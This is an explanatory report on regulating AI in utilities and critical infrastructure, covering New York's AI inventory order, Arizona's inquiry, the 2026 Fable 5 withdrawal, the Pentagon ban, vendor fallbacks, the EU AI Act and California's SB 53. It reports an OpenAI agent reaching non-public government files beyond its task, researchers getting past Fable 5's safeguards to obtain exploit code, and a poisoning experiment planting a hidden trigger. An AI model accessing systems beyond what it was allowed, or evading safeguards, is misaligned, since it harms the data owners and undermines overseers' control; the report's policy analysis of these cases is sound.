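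The commission intends to judge the policies against commonly accepted AI governance frameworks and each utility's duty to provide safe and reliable service. The duty matters more because it is legally binding, while the frameworks are mostly voluntary.

The commission is addressing cyberattacks on utilities in a separate case, 25-M-0302. It opened the case in June 2025 and published draft regulations for comment, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York Public Service Commission Takes Steps to Protect Critical Energy Infrastructure*. The AI order therefore matters most for failures that don't involve an attacker, such as wrong advice or a changed model, which federal cybersecurity rules mostly don't cover.

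### "Step zero"

Dennis DiBari, who presented the order for the department's staff, called it "step zero" in taking stock of utilities' AI. He said he would propose that the commission make utilities update their inventories as new uses emerge during the proceeding. Rory Christian, who chairs the commission, said utilities would file reports twice a year.

The order requires only the two filings. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) described the semiannual reports as mandatory, and much of the public probably understood them that way. A utility that files once in November complies with the order as written. The commission would probably have to issue another order to make the later reports binding.

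The News International also reported that utilities must state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI. Ampyx Cyber's summary of the order does not mention this requirement, so it may also come from the session. It would be a useful addition because it would distinguish the old forecasting programs from the general-purpose models.

### What the utilities have disclosed

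No press or trade report on the November filings appears to have come out by early December 2026. It is unclear whether all 12 utilities met the deadline, whether the commission's Secretary gave any of them more time, or whether they disclosed anything about their vendors and base models.

The public information predates the deadline. Con Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, early detection of equipment problems, inspections and mapping. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to free up room on the grid for large new customers. It said it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data. The New York Power Authority, a state-owned producer, has used AI on drone images to decide where to trim trees.

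Several of these look like prediction or image analysis. Con Edison's customer service is the most likely place for a language model, but the company did not describe the software.

### If the vendor will not name its model

The order covers uses of AI regardless of who built the software, so utilities must list products bought from vendors as well as programs they wrote themselves. It is less clear how much they must disclose about what is inside those products. They must describe the AI system, its objective and the human oversight, but Ampyx Cyber mentions no requirement to name the underlying general-purpose model or its version.

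Suppose a New York utility buys an assistant that reads crews' notes and tells dispatchers which repairs look urgent. The vendor treats its choice of base model as a trade secret. The utility could truthfully file this:

| Item | Entry | What the commission learns |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Repair assistant, part of the vendor's outage software | The product and perhaps the vendor |
| Kind of model | Generative | That it can hallucinate |
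| Objective | Rank repairs by urgency, using crews' notes | Where a wrong answer would do harm |
| Human oversight | A dispatcher reads the ranking and decides | Who is supposed to catch an error |
| Base model and version | The vendor declines to name it | That the utility asked and got no answer |

The first four rows would satisfy the order as Ampyx Cyber describes it, and the last is optional. Staff might object that an entry without a model is not "detailed and descriptive", as the order requires. The utility would then have to go back to the vendor, which has no duty to reply because the order binds only utilities.

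If the vendor reveals the model under a confidentiality agreement, the utility could ask to file the model's name privately. EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), a trade article, notes that the federal grid standards already allow confidential filings for sensitive details. It argues that regulators need to know what a system does, what authority it has, how well it has performed and what its records show, but not how its makers built it.

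That line makes sense for training data and model design, but less so for the model's name, which gives a competitor little. Without the name, nobody can tell whether two products share a fault. As a hypothetical example, suppose the 12 utilities list 30 generative products from ten vendors, and 22 of the products run on the same model. The commission would see ten suppliers and might conclude that a single failure could not do much damage. Only an inventory that names models could reveal how many products depend on the same one. New York is unusually well placed to ask for model names, because one body receives the lists of many utilities.

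An inventory can also miss a product entirely. EEPower writes that most utilities license their models instead of building them, and that most run more AI than their leaders realise because it sits inside vendors' platforms and control systems, often with no single owner. The article gives no figures, and its author's advice suits companies that sell such help, but the claim fits the way AI features arrive in ordinary updates. A utility that asks each department what AI it uses will learn about the tools people chose but may miss a feature that a vendor switched on, so its filing could be incomplete even if everyone answered honestly. The utility would find more by asking all its software vendors in writing whether their products contain or call a model, and component lists would make the search quicker where vendors supply them.

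### Arizona's inquiry

Arizona started its inquiry before New York and asked for less. On 24 March 2026 Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened a docket, the public file for a proceeding, on using AI to deliver energy and water "more efficiently and reliably". She wrote to the state's largest utilities that day after hearing about AI at industry conferences, according to Priest in *Power play*. The inquiry covers electric and gas companies and the two largest classes of water company, and requests information about AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and equipment purchases (Arizona Corporation Commission, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry*, 2026).

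EEPower describes the docket as "directing" utilities to explain their AI use, but the commission's release uses the word "requests". The release treats AI mainly as an opportunity, although it mentions secure use. New York's order starts from the risks and sets a deadline.

Arizona Public Service, a large electric utility, filed a response in April. Targeted News Service reports that the commission held a workshop on 21 October, at which it had planned to hear from EPRI, four utilities and its own staff.

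In a workshop, unlike on a form, a commissioner can ask an engineer what happened the last time the software was wrong and follow up on the answer. But the utilities that come to a voluntary discussion are likely to be the ones with something good to show, and four companies are too few to show how much AI a whole state's utilities use. New York's compulsory list is better for that. The two methods would work well in sequence, with commissioners using the inventory to decide which utilities to question.

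### How an inventory goes out of date

Ampyx Cyber's main criticism, which applies to both states, is that they ask utilities to describe their AI at one moment even though the systems keep changing. The problem is real, though the company sells compliance advice to utilities and so has an interest in continuous record-keeping.

If a utility files on 16 November and its vendor replaces the model on 1 December, the inventory would be out of date for five and a half months, until the next report is due in mid-May.

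Updating the inventory for every new use, as DiBari proposed, would not solve this, because putting a new model inside the same repair assistant is not a new use. The assistant still ranks repairs and a dispatcher still decides, so the first four rows in the example stay the same. An inventory that omits model names can stay accurate for years while the software it lists gets better or worse.

EEPower recommends logging every retraining and update of an AI model as carefully as engineers log a change to a protection relay, the device that disconnects a faulty line. Utilities are already used to this kind of logging, but for a hosted model they depend on the vendor to tell them about changes.

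The utility also needs a record of what the AI did. One expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) believes that most utilities could not retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons. If the expert is right, a commission investigating a bad repair decision might find the assistant in the inventory but still be unable to learn what it told the dispatcher.

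### An agent in Australia

Even a model's developer can lose track of what it does. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation got into non-public files on a Medicare statistics website run by Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance. OpenAI became aware of this about eight weeks later, on 11 August, and emailed the agency on 10 September. Australia's prime minister made the incident public on 24 September, Ampyx Cyber reports. On 1 October, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a second incident in June, in which a model had reached a web application holding historical fire data. The company said its models had taken actions it did not intend.

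The case involved no utility or infrastructure vendor, but it is relevant to New York's order because OpenAI ran both the model and the test environment, so it had better access to the records than any customer would. Ampyx Cyber infers that a utility whose vendor controls an agent will usually see less than the developer does.

The inference is reasonable, but OpenAI's agent went wrong on somebody else's website, while a utility's agent would mostly act on the utility's own systems. Staff there might notice something odd sooner, but only if they had logs and someone read them.

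An inventory entry for the Australian agent could have read "researches public spending on medicines". That would have been accurate on 18 June, but a regulator could not have predicted from it what happened. Regulators can use a list of purposes to decide which systems to examine. The second filing, on testing, oversight and override, is more relevant here because a limit on which websites an agent may open could have stopped the agent.

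### What the commission can do with the answers

The commission cannot fine a software company for keeping its base model secret, but it can influence what utilities buy because it decides which costs they may pass on to customers. It could let a utility recover the cost of an AI product only if the contract requires the vendor to name the model, give notice of changes and keep logs. A vendor with no rival could still refuse, and the utility would then have to give up a useful tool or pay for it from its profits.

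The way commissions set prices already affects the choice between local and cloud models. Utilities generally earn a return on equipment they buy but only recover the cost of services they subscribe to. EEPower criticizes this for pushing utilities towards systems on their own premises even where a cloud service would suit customers better. Local systems do have a benefit when dispatchers act on a model's advice, because a model on the utility's own server stays the same until someone installs another.

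EEPower also warns that detailed rules quickly become outdated, because AI changes in months and rulemaking takes years. That is a good reason not to prescribe a particular test or type of model, but a weak reason to leave out the model's name, version and date of last change, which a vendor can supply for any model. A utility with 40 AI products that spent 15 minutes a month on each would need only ten hours a month to keep those three entries current, provided the vendors answered.

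The same entries would help if a model suddenly became unavailable, because the commission could see within an hour which utilities had lost it. The policies in the second filing include ways for staff to override an AI system that gives a bad answer. Utilities would need a different plan to work without the system for weeks, and the order, as Ampyx Cyber describes it, does not require one.

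## June 2026: two models withdrawn by government order

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. The order stayed in force for 18 days.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

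### Who lost access, and how fast

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time (11:21 p.m. in central Europe), according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were off worldwide by midnight, R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports, so customers had less than seven hours' warning.

The order did not cover US citizens or lawful residents, but they lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A hospital may know which of its physicians are citizens, but a request that reaches the developer through a vendor's account does not normally include that information. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check nationality.

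Anthropic's older models kept working. No published report appears to document any effect on a vendor that serves utilities or hospitals. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and makers of plant or hospital software usually take longer than that to test and ship a new model. The case is good evidence of how quickly access can end, but not of how much harm would follow if a government withdrew a model that vendors had used for a year.

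### A licence requirement sent by letter

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Vendors and operators are not parties to such a letter, and nobody has to tell them about it. Bloomberg published this letter on 16 June.

The order's legal basis is doubtful, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreign nationals everywhere. Export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But Fable 5 users receive answers and never see the model's weights or code, so it is unclear what technology Anthropic has released to them.

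Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Rozenshtein (2026) adds in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. He considers Commerce's authority plausible on its face. However, the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members doubted the existing law covered it. A company sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the question undecided.

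### The reasons given

The letter gave no details of the security concern. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

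Anthropic says that weaker models on the market could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that nothing about Fable 5 made it uniquely dangerous, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The most detailed technical account comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the matter, and the government has not published a comparable one.

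### The model that came back

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, including software vendors, regained access a little later.

The model returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic added to stop the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier works in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the return some users also complained of weaker performance.

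Suppose a vendor had built an assistant that checks control scripts for errors. After 1 July, some of its answers would come from a different model under the same product name. Anthropic announced the change and notifies users when it blocks a request, but an engineer at a power station would see that notice only if the vendor's product displayed it. The vendor would need to repeat its tests even though the model it had chosen was available again.

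### Government review before release

Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the review as voluntary, and the order states that it imposes no licensing requirement.

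The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls turned the voluntary scheme into licensing in practice. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and a wider launch followed only after the administration approved it in July. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published its framework in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

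A delayed release does little harm to a utility because no product depends on the model yet, but withdrawing a model that products already use does more. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, and wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The safeguards it proposes don't include a transition period for customers.

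Such a notice period is hard to design, because 30 days' notice to a waterworks also gives attackers 30 more days to use the model. Letting known organizations keep access would be easier. The government did this on 26 June, when it allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the controls.

### The Pentagon's ban

Anthropic was already in court against another department, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. That department had used Claude since 2024 and wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

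On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered the company's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The military therefore had up to six months to replace Claude, while Fable 5's customers had one evening to replace that model.

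Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts have split over them:

- **Military procurement law.** On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled the designation unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against a critic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports.
- **Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.** On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

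The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk in terms of sabotage, malicious functions, stolen data and other manipulation of a system. Anthropic argued that this definition requires bad intent. The majority held that it does not and looked at the company's conduct instead. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, read the law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that openly stated licence terms could now make a supplier count as a security risk.

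On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

The ban doesn't apply to utilities or hospitals. Government lawyers also said that defence contractors could use Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A vendor that sells to an army base and a city waterworks could therefore keep Claude in the city's version.

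### Whether these powers respond to technical risk

The June order responded to a technical finding about what an attacker could do with the model, not about whether the model gives a plant operator sound advice. If Fable 5 had recommended dangerous chlorine doses, an export rule would have been an odd way to stop it, and it would have left US users with access unless the developer cut off everyone.

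The Pentagon's case began as a disagreement over contract terms. The majority's reading points to a real technical weakness, since a developer that can restrict a running system can also stop it from working. But any model whose developer controls access to it has the same weakness, while the ban singled out one company. Meanwhile, Commerce had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models before release. The two departments had different aims and reached different judgments about the same supplier, and neither was assessing the risks to infrastructure.

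### What a vendor must do when a model disappears

Developers also retire old models routinely, with more warning. Anthropic has promised in its published policy to give at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and Amazon has promised at least six months' notice on its Bedrock hosting service. The notice goes to the direct customer, which is usually the vendor rather than the hospital.

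Whether it has 60 days or one evening, the vendor has much the same work to do:

1. Find every feature that calls the model, including fallback settings that nobody has used lately.
2. Decide whether to replace the model or turn the feature off.
3. Re-test the standing instructions. Wording that made one model list every alarm may lead another to summarise them, and software that expects a table may fail when it receives a paragraph.
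4. Re-test the safeguards, including what the new model refuses to answer and which commands it can send.
5. Check the terms. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, which a hospital might not accept.
6. Tell the operators what changed, so they can repeat their own tests.

Some vendors set their software to switch to another model automatically when the first becomes unavailable. This keeps the assistant running, but staff are less likely to notice an unannounced change of model than an outage. That may be acceptable for an assistant that only drafts messages. If the assistant advises on pumps or breakers, it is safer to turn it off until someone has tested the replacement.

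### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The best-measured case of one supplier's failure hitting many customers at once involved ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its protection program, and they crashed. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers could not restart properly, and staff had to repair them one by one.

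*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) used internet scans to look for hospital services that went offline on the day of the outage. It found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly concerned patients, such as access to health records. More than half of the services were back within six hours.

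CrowdStrike rejected the study, pointing out that the researchers had not confirmed which hospitals used its product. Microsoft's cloud also had an outage around the same time, so CrowdStrike probably did not cause every disruption. But the scans missed systems that can't be seen from the internet, so the count may be too low.

If a hosted model failed, hospitals would lose one feature instead of whole computers, and staff would have no machines to repair. But a hundred hospitals with the same supplier would still all need help on the same morning.

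### What a fallback costs

The costs below are illustrative and assume the test suggested earlier for a water plant, at a little over eight hours a time.

| Fallback | Cost | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Second hosted model in reserve | About 33 hours of checking a year if the reserve model changes four times, plus a second contract; little for an idle model | Still needs the internet and the vendor |
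| Local copy of a downloadable model | About eight hours of checking per version, plus a machine and someone to maintain it | May give weaker answers; the vendor's software has to support it |
| Manual procedure | 192 hours a year for 12 operators who each practise for half a day every quarter | Slower, and useless if nobody practises |

In June an older Claude model would have been enough as a reserve, because the order covered only two models. A ban like the Pentagon's covers all of a company's products, so only a model from another developer would help. The vendor can do the general testing once for all its customers, which takes far less work than having 200 utilities each spend eight hours on it, but each plant still has to check its own tags and procedures.

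A local copy of a model gives the most protection against a sudden order, because nobody can switch it off remotely. The cost depends on the model's size. At one byte per weight, a model with 30 billion weights needs about 30 gigabytes of memory and can run on a single graphics card that costs thousands of dollars. A model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes, which requires specialised servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Many downloadable models are Chinese, which could become a problem under the August order on foreign grid equipment.

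Manual work is the only fallback that still helps if the vendor closes. It is also the easiest to lose, because an assistant that works well removes the reason to keep the staff. Outage review at California's grid operator takes the equivalent of about seven full-time people. If the operator cut those jobs because of Genie, it could not rehire and train seven analysts in the time Fable 5's customers had.

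## Duties on model developers in the EU, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York have passed standing laws for companies that train general-purpose models, whereas the US government used an export rule in June 2026 to restrict one developer's models after their release. The two state laws bind only the developer, but the EU's AI Act can also bind the software vendor and the infrastructure operator.

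A hypothetical accident shows how the laws differ. A vendor takes an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on water treatment manuals. It sells waterworks in Europe and the United States the resulting software, which recommends chemical doses. One plant, which adds caustic soda to make its water less corrosive to pipes, switches from a 25% solution to a 50% one. The software keeps recommending the pump rate for the weaker solution. An operator uses that rate, the water gets more than twice the intended dose, and 40 people need treatment for burns.

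### What a developer owes companies that build on its model

The AI Act uses the word "provider" for both the company that trains a general-purpose model and the vendor that sells an AI system under its own name. It calls the operator a "deployer".

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, to:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and show it to regulators on request;
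- give vendors that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

An annex sets the minimum information that developers must give vendors, including the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, its release date, licence and size, the longest input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The annex does not list test results or error rates, though a vendor could argue that it needs them to understand a model's limitations.

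The developer must keep this information up to date, so a new model version should come with new documents. Article 53 doesn't require the developer to give notice before the change, and the documents go to the vendor, not the utility.

The European Commission points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice for meeting these duties. Developers that sign it promise to answer vendors' requests for further information within 14 days in normal circumstances. Following an official EU standard would create a legal presumption that a developer complies, but following the code does not. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models.

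### The exemption for open-source models

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary.

The vendor in the example may therefore have no right under Article 53 to anything that isn't already public. The exemption makes some sense, because a vendor with the weights can run its own tests and keep the same version for years. But the vendor can't tell from the weights which tests the developer ran or where the model did badly. The training summary is also brief, and might mention a large collection of web pages without showing whether the training data included much about water chemistry.

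### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Its developer must notify the Commission and, under Article 55:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
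- protect the model against theft and attack.

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health or safety that can spread at scale through the products built on a model. A flaw that caused the same dosing error at sixty waterworks might qualify, but an accident at one plant probably wouldn't. The Code of Practice concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, but a developer that tests mainly for those four is unlikely to discover that its model overlooks a change in a chemical's strength.

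Signatories also have to divide responsibility for systemic risk among their staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A vendor with a serious complaint would benefit if a named person had to deal with it. But these roles cover systemic risks, so a complaint about one dosing product could still go to ordinary customer support.

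### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission could not fine developers under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order developers to fix problems, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

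The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. The effect on a vendor could resemble that of the US order against Fable 5. The Act allows the Commission to discuss a problem with the developer first and accept binding commitments, which makes an overnight withdrawal less likely, but the Act doesn't guarantee vendors or utilities time to find a replacement.

### When a vendor becomes the model's provider

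Fine-tuning can make a vendor the provider of the changed model, with duties under Article 53 of the EU AI Act. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines apply this when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the vendor cannot find that figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations if the original model has systemic risk, or a third of 10<sup>23</sup> if it does not.

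Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, a word or part of a word. Suppose the original model has 30 billion weights and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations
- One third of that: 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>
- Fine-tuning on 50 million tokens of manuals, read three times: 6 × 30 billion × 150 million = 2.7 × 10<sup>19</sup>

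The vendor would need about 22,000 times as much computing to reach the threshold for becoming the model's provider. Almost no company that adapts a model for waterworks will reach it, and nobody has to document the adapted version under Article 53.

The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures how much computing a vendor used rather than how much the model's behaviour changed. In the poisoning experiment described earlier, about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger. A vendor could do comparable damage by accident if it trained its model on manuals for the wrong concentration.

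Under a different rule, Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk *system* if it puts its own name on one, substantially changes one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A utility could become a provider by connecting a general chat program to its control software and relying on it as a pressure alarm.

The company that first sold the program must then help the new provider. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that help includes documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the first seller clearly specified that nobody may turn its program into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough, so many sellers will probably include one.

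### Which software counts as high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Digital Omnibus redefined "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property;
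- its failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a product can meet the failure test even if it seems unrelated to safety. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety, so a vendor can't exclude a dosing advisor just by calling it a "user assistant".

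The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 read the category more narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Software that only informs, supports or optimises falls outside, and so does software used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission gives these examples:

| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | Commission's reason |
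|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
| Forecast of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | The same |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | Monitors critical functions |
| Warning to a grid control centre of a likely outage | No | One precaution among several; the operator decides |
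| Maintenance predictions for a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |

The examples about anomalies and outage warnings are hard to tell apart, since both systems inform a person who then decides. The dosing advisor also leaves the decision to an operator, so its vendor could rely on the outage example. But the Commission based that example on the fact that a false warning does not cause an outage. A wrong dose can injure people if an operator trusts it, so the wording of the law favours treating the advisor as high-risk. The Commission does not appear to have published final guidelines by early December 2026.

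Under the draft, the utility must also be a "critical entity", a status that each member state gives to its most important operators under a separate directive. McCann FitzGerald notes that the same system falls outside the category at a utility without that status. Small waterworks are the least likely to have it, although their customers can be burned just as badly.

The utility does not have to tell the vendor whether it has the status and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents. If it forgets, a vendor might unknowingly sell it a high-risk system.

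### What the vendor of a high-risk system must do

The vendor of a high-risk system has the fullest set of duties in the Act. It must:

1. identify the risks of the system, including foreseeable misuse, and reduce them;
2. check the quality of the data it used for training and testing;
3. build in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee and override the system;
4. reach a suitable level of accuracy and state it in the instructions;
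5. run a quality management system and keep technical documentation;
6. assess whether the system meets the rules, declare that it does, and register it with the national authority;
7. monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents.

In the EU, vendors of AI for infrastructure carry out the assessment themselves, with no outside inspector, and sign a declaration. Authorities can check the documents and fine a vendor that cannot back up its declaration. Software companies signed a similar statement for US agencies until OMB withdrew the requirement in January 2026.

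These duties deal with unannounced model changes better than any US rule covered so far. A vendor that makes a substantial change its original assessment did not anticipate must assess the system again before supplying the new version. Replacing the base model would probably count. The vendor cannot comply unless it learns of the change, which matters when its system calls a hosted model that the developer can update.

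The EU AI Act requires a written agreement between the vendor and any company that supplies a model, tool or component for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply. A vendor could reasonably insist on notice of new model versions, because it cannot vouch for the system's accuracy without testing them.

Suppliers of free open-source tools do not need the agreement, but developers of general-purpose models do, even when the model is open-source. The Omnibus also made breaches of this rule subject to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. It is unclear how a vendor and a developer would make the agreement when the vendor only downloads a file. The developer could put the necessary information in its licence, or the vendor could ask for a separate contract and choose another model if it gets no reply.

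The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, while national authorities supervise high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many products whose maker also developed the underlying model, but excluded products used in critical infrastructure. After an accident, the national authority might have the vendor's documentation while the Commission has the model developer's.

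### The delay under the Digital Omnibus

None of the high-risk duties binds a vendor yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union signed the Omnibus on 8 July and published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later, just before the old deadline. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including water, gas, heating and electricity;
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

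One official reason is that the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, according to the European Parliament, and were still working on the rest.

Systems that reach the market before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the product type, so a vendor that sells one dosing advisor in November 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules. If the system is intended for public authorities, which may include some town waterworks, the vendor must comply by 2 August 2030.

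The exemption gives vendors a reason to keep an old model. That protects utilities from sudden changes but discourages vendors from switching to a model that makes fewer mistakes.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. She thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, so she objects that the EU postponed them without lightening them. Someone who wants strict rules for water plants could also object to the 16-month delay, because the plants are already buying the software.

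### What the EU's cybersecurity laws add

Two other EU laws deal mainly with security. The NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large operators in sectors such as energy, drinking water and health to manage cyber risks, including those from direct suppliers. They must also send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Besides component lists and reports of exploited flaws, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and, from December 2027, to design products securely and supply security updates. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's main security requirements also satisfies those of the AI Act. An attacker who tampered with the dosing advisor would trigger duties under both NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act. A miscalculation without tampering would probably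 trigger none for the vendor. Whether it triggers any for the utility depends on whether the authorities count the bad dose as an incident in its computer systems.

### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, is much narrower. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A vendor that fine-tunes a frontier model isn't covered unless it used that much computing itself. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large".

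Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Large ones must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The incident must also involve a frontier model that does one of three things:

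- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the law excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

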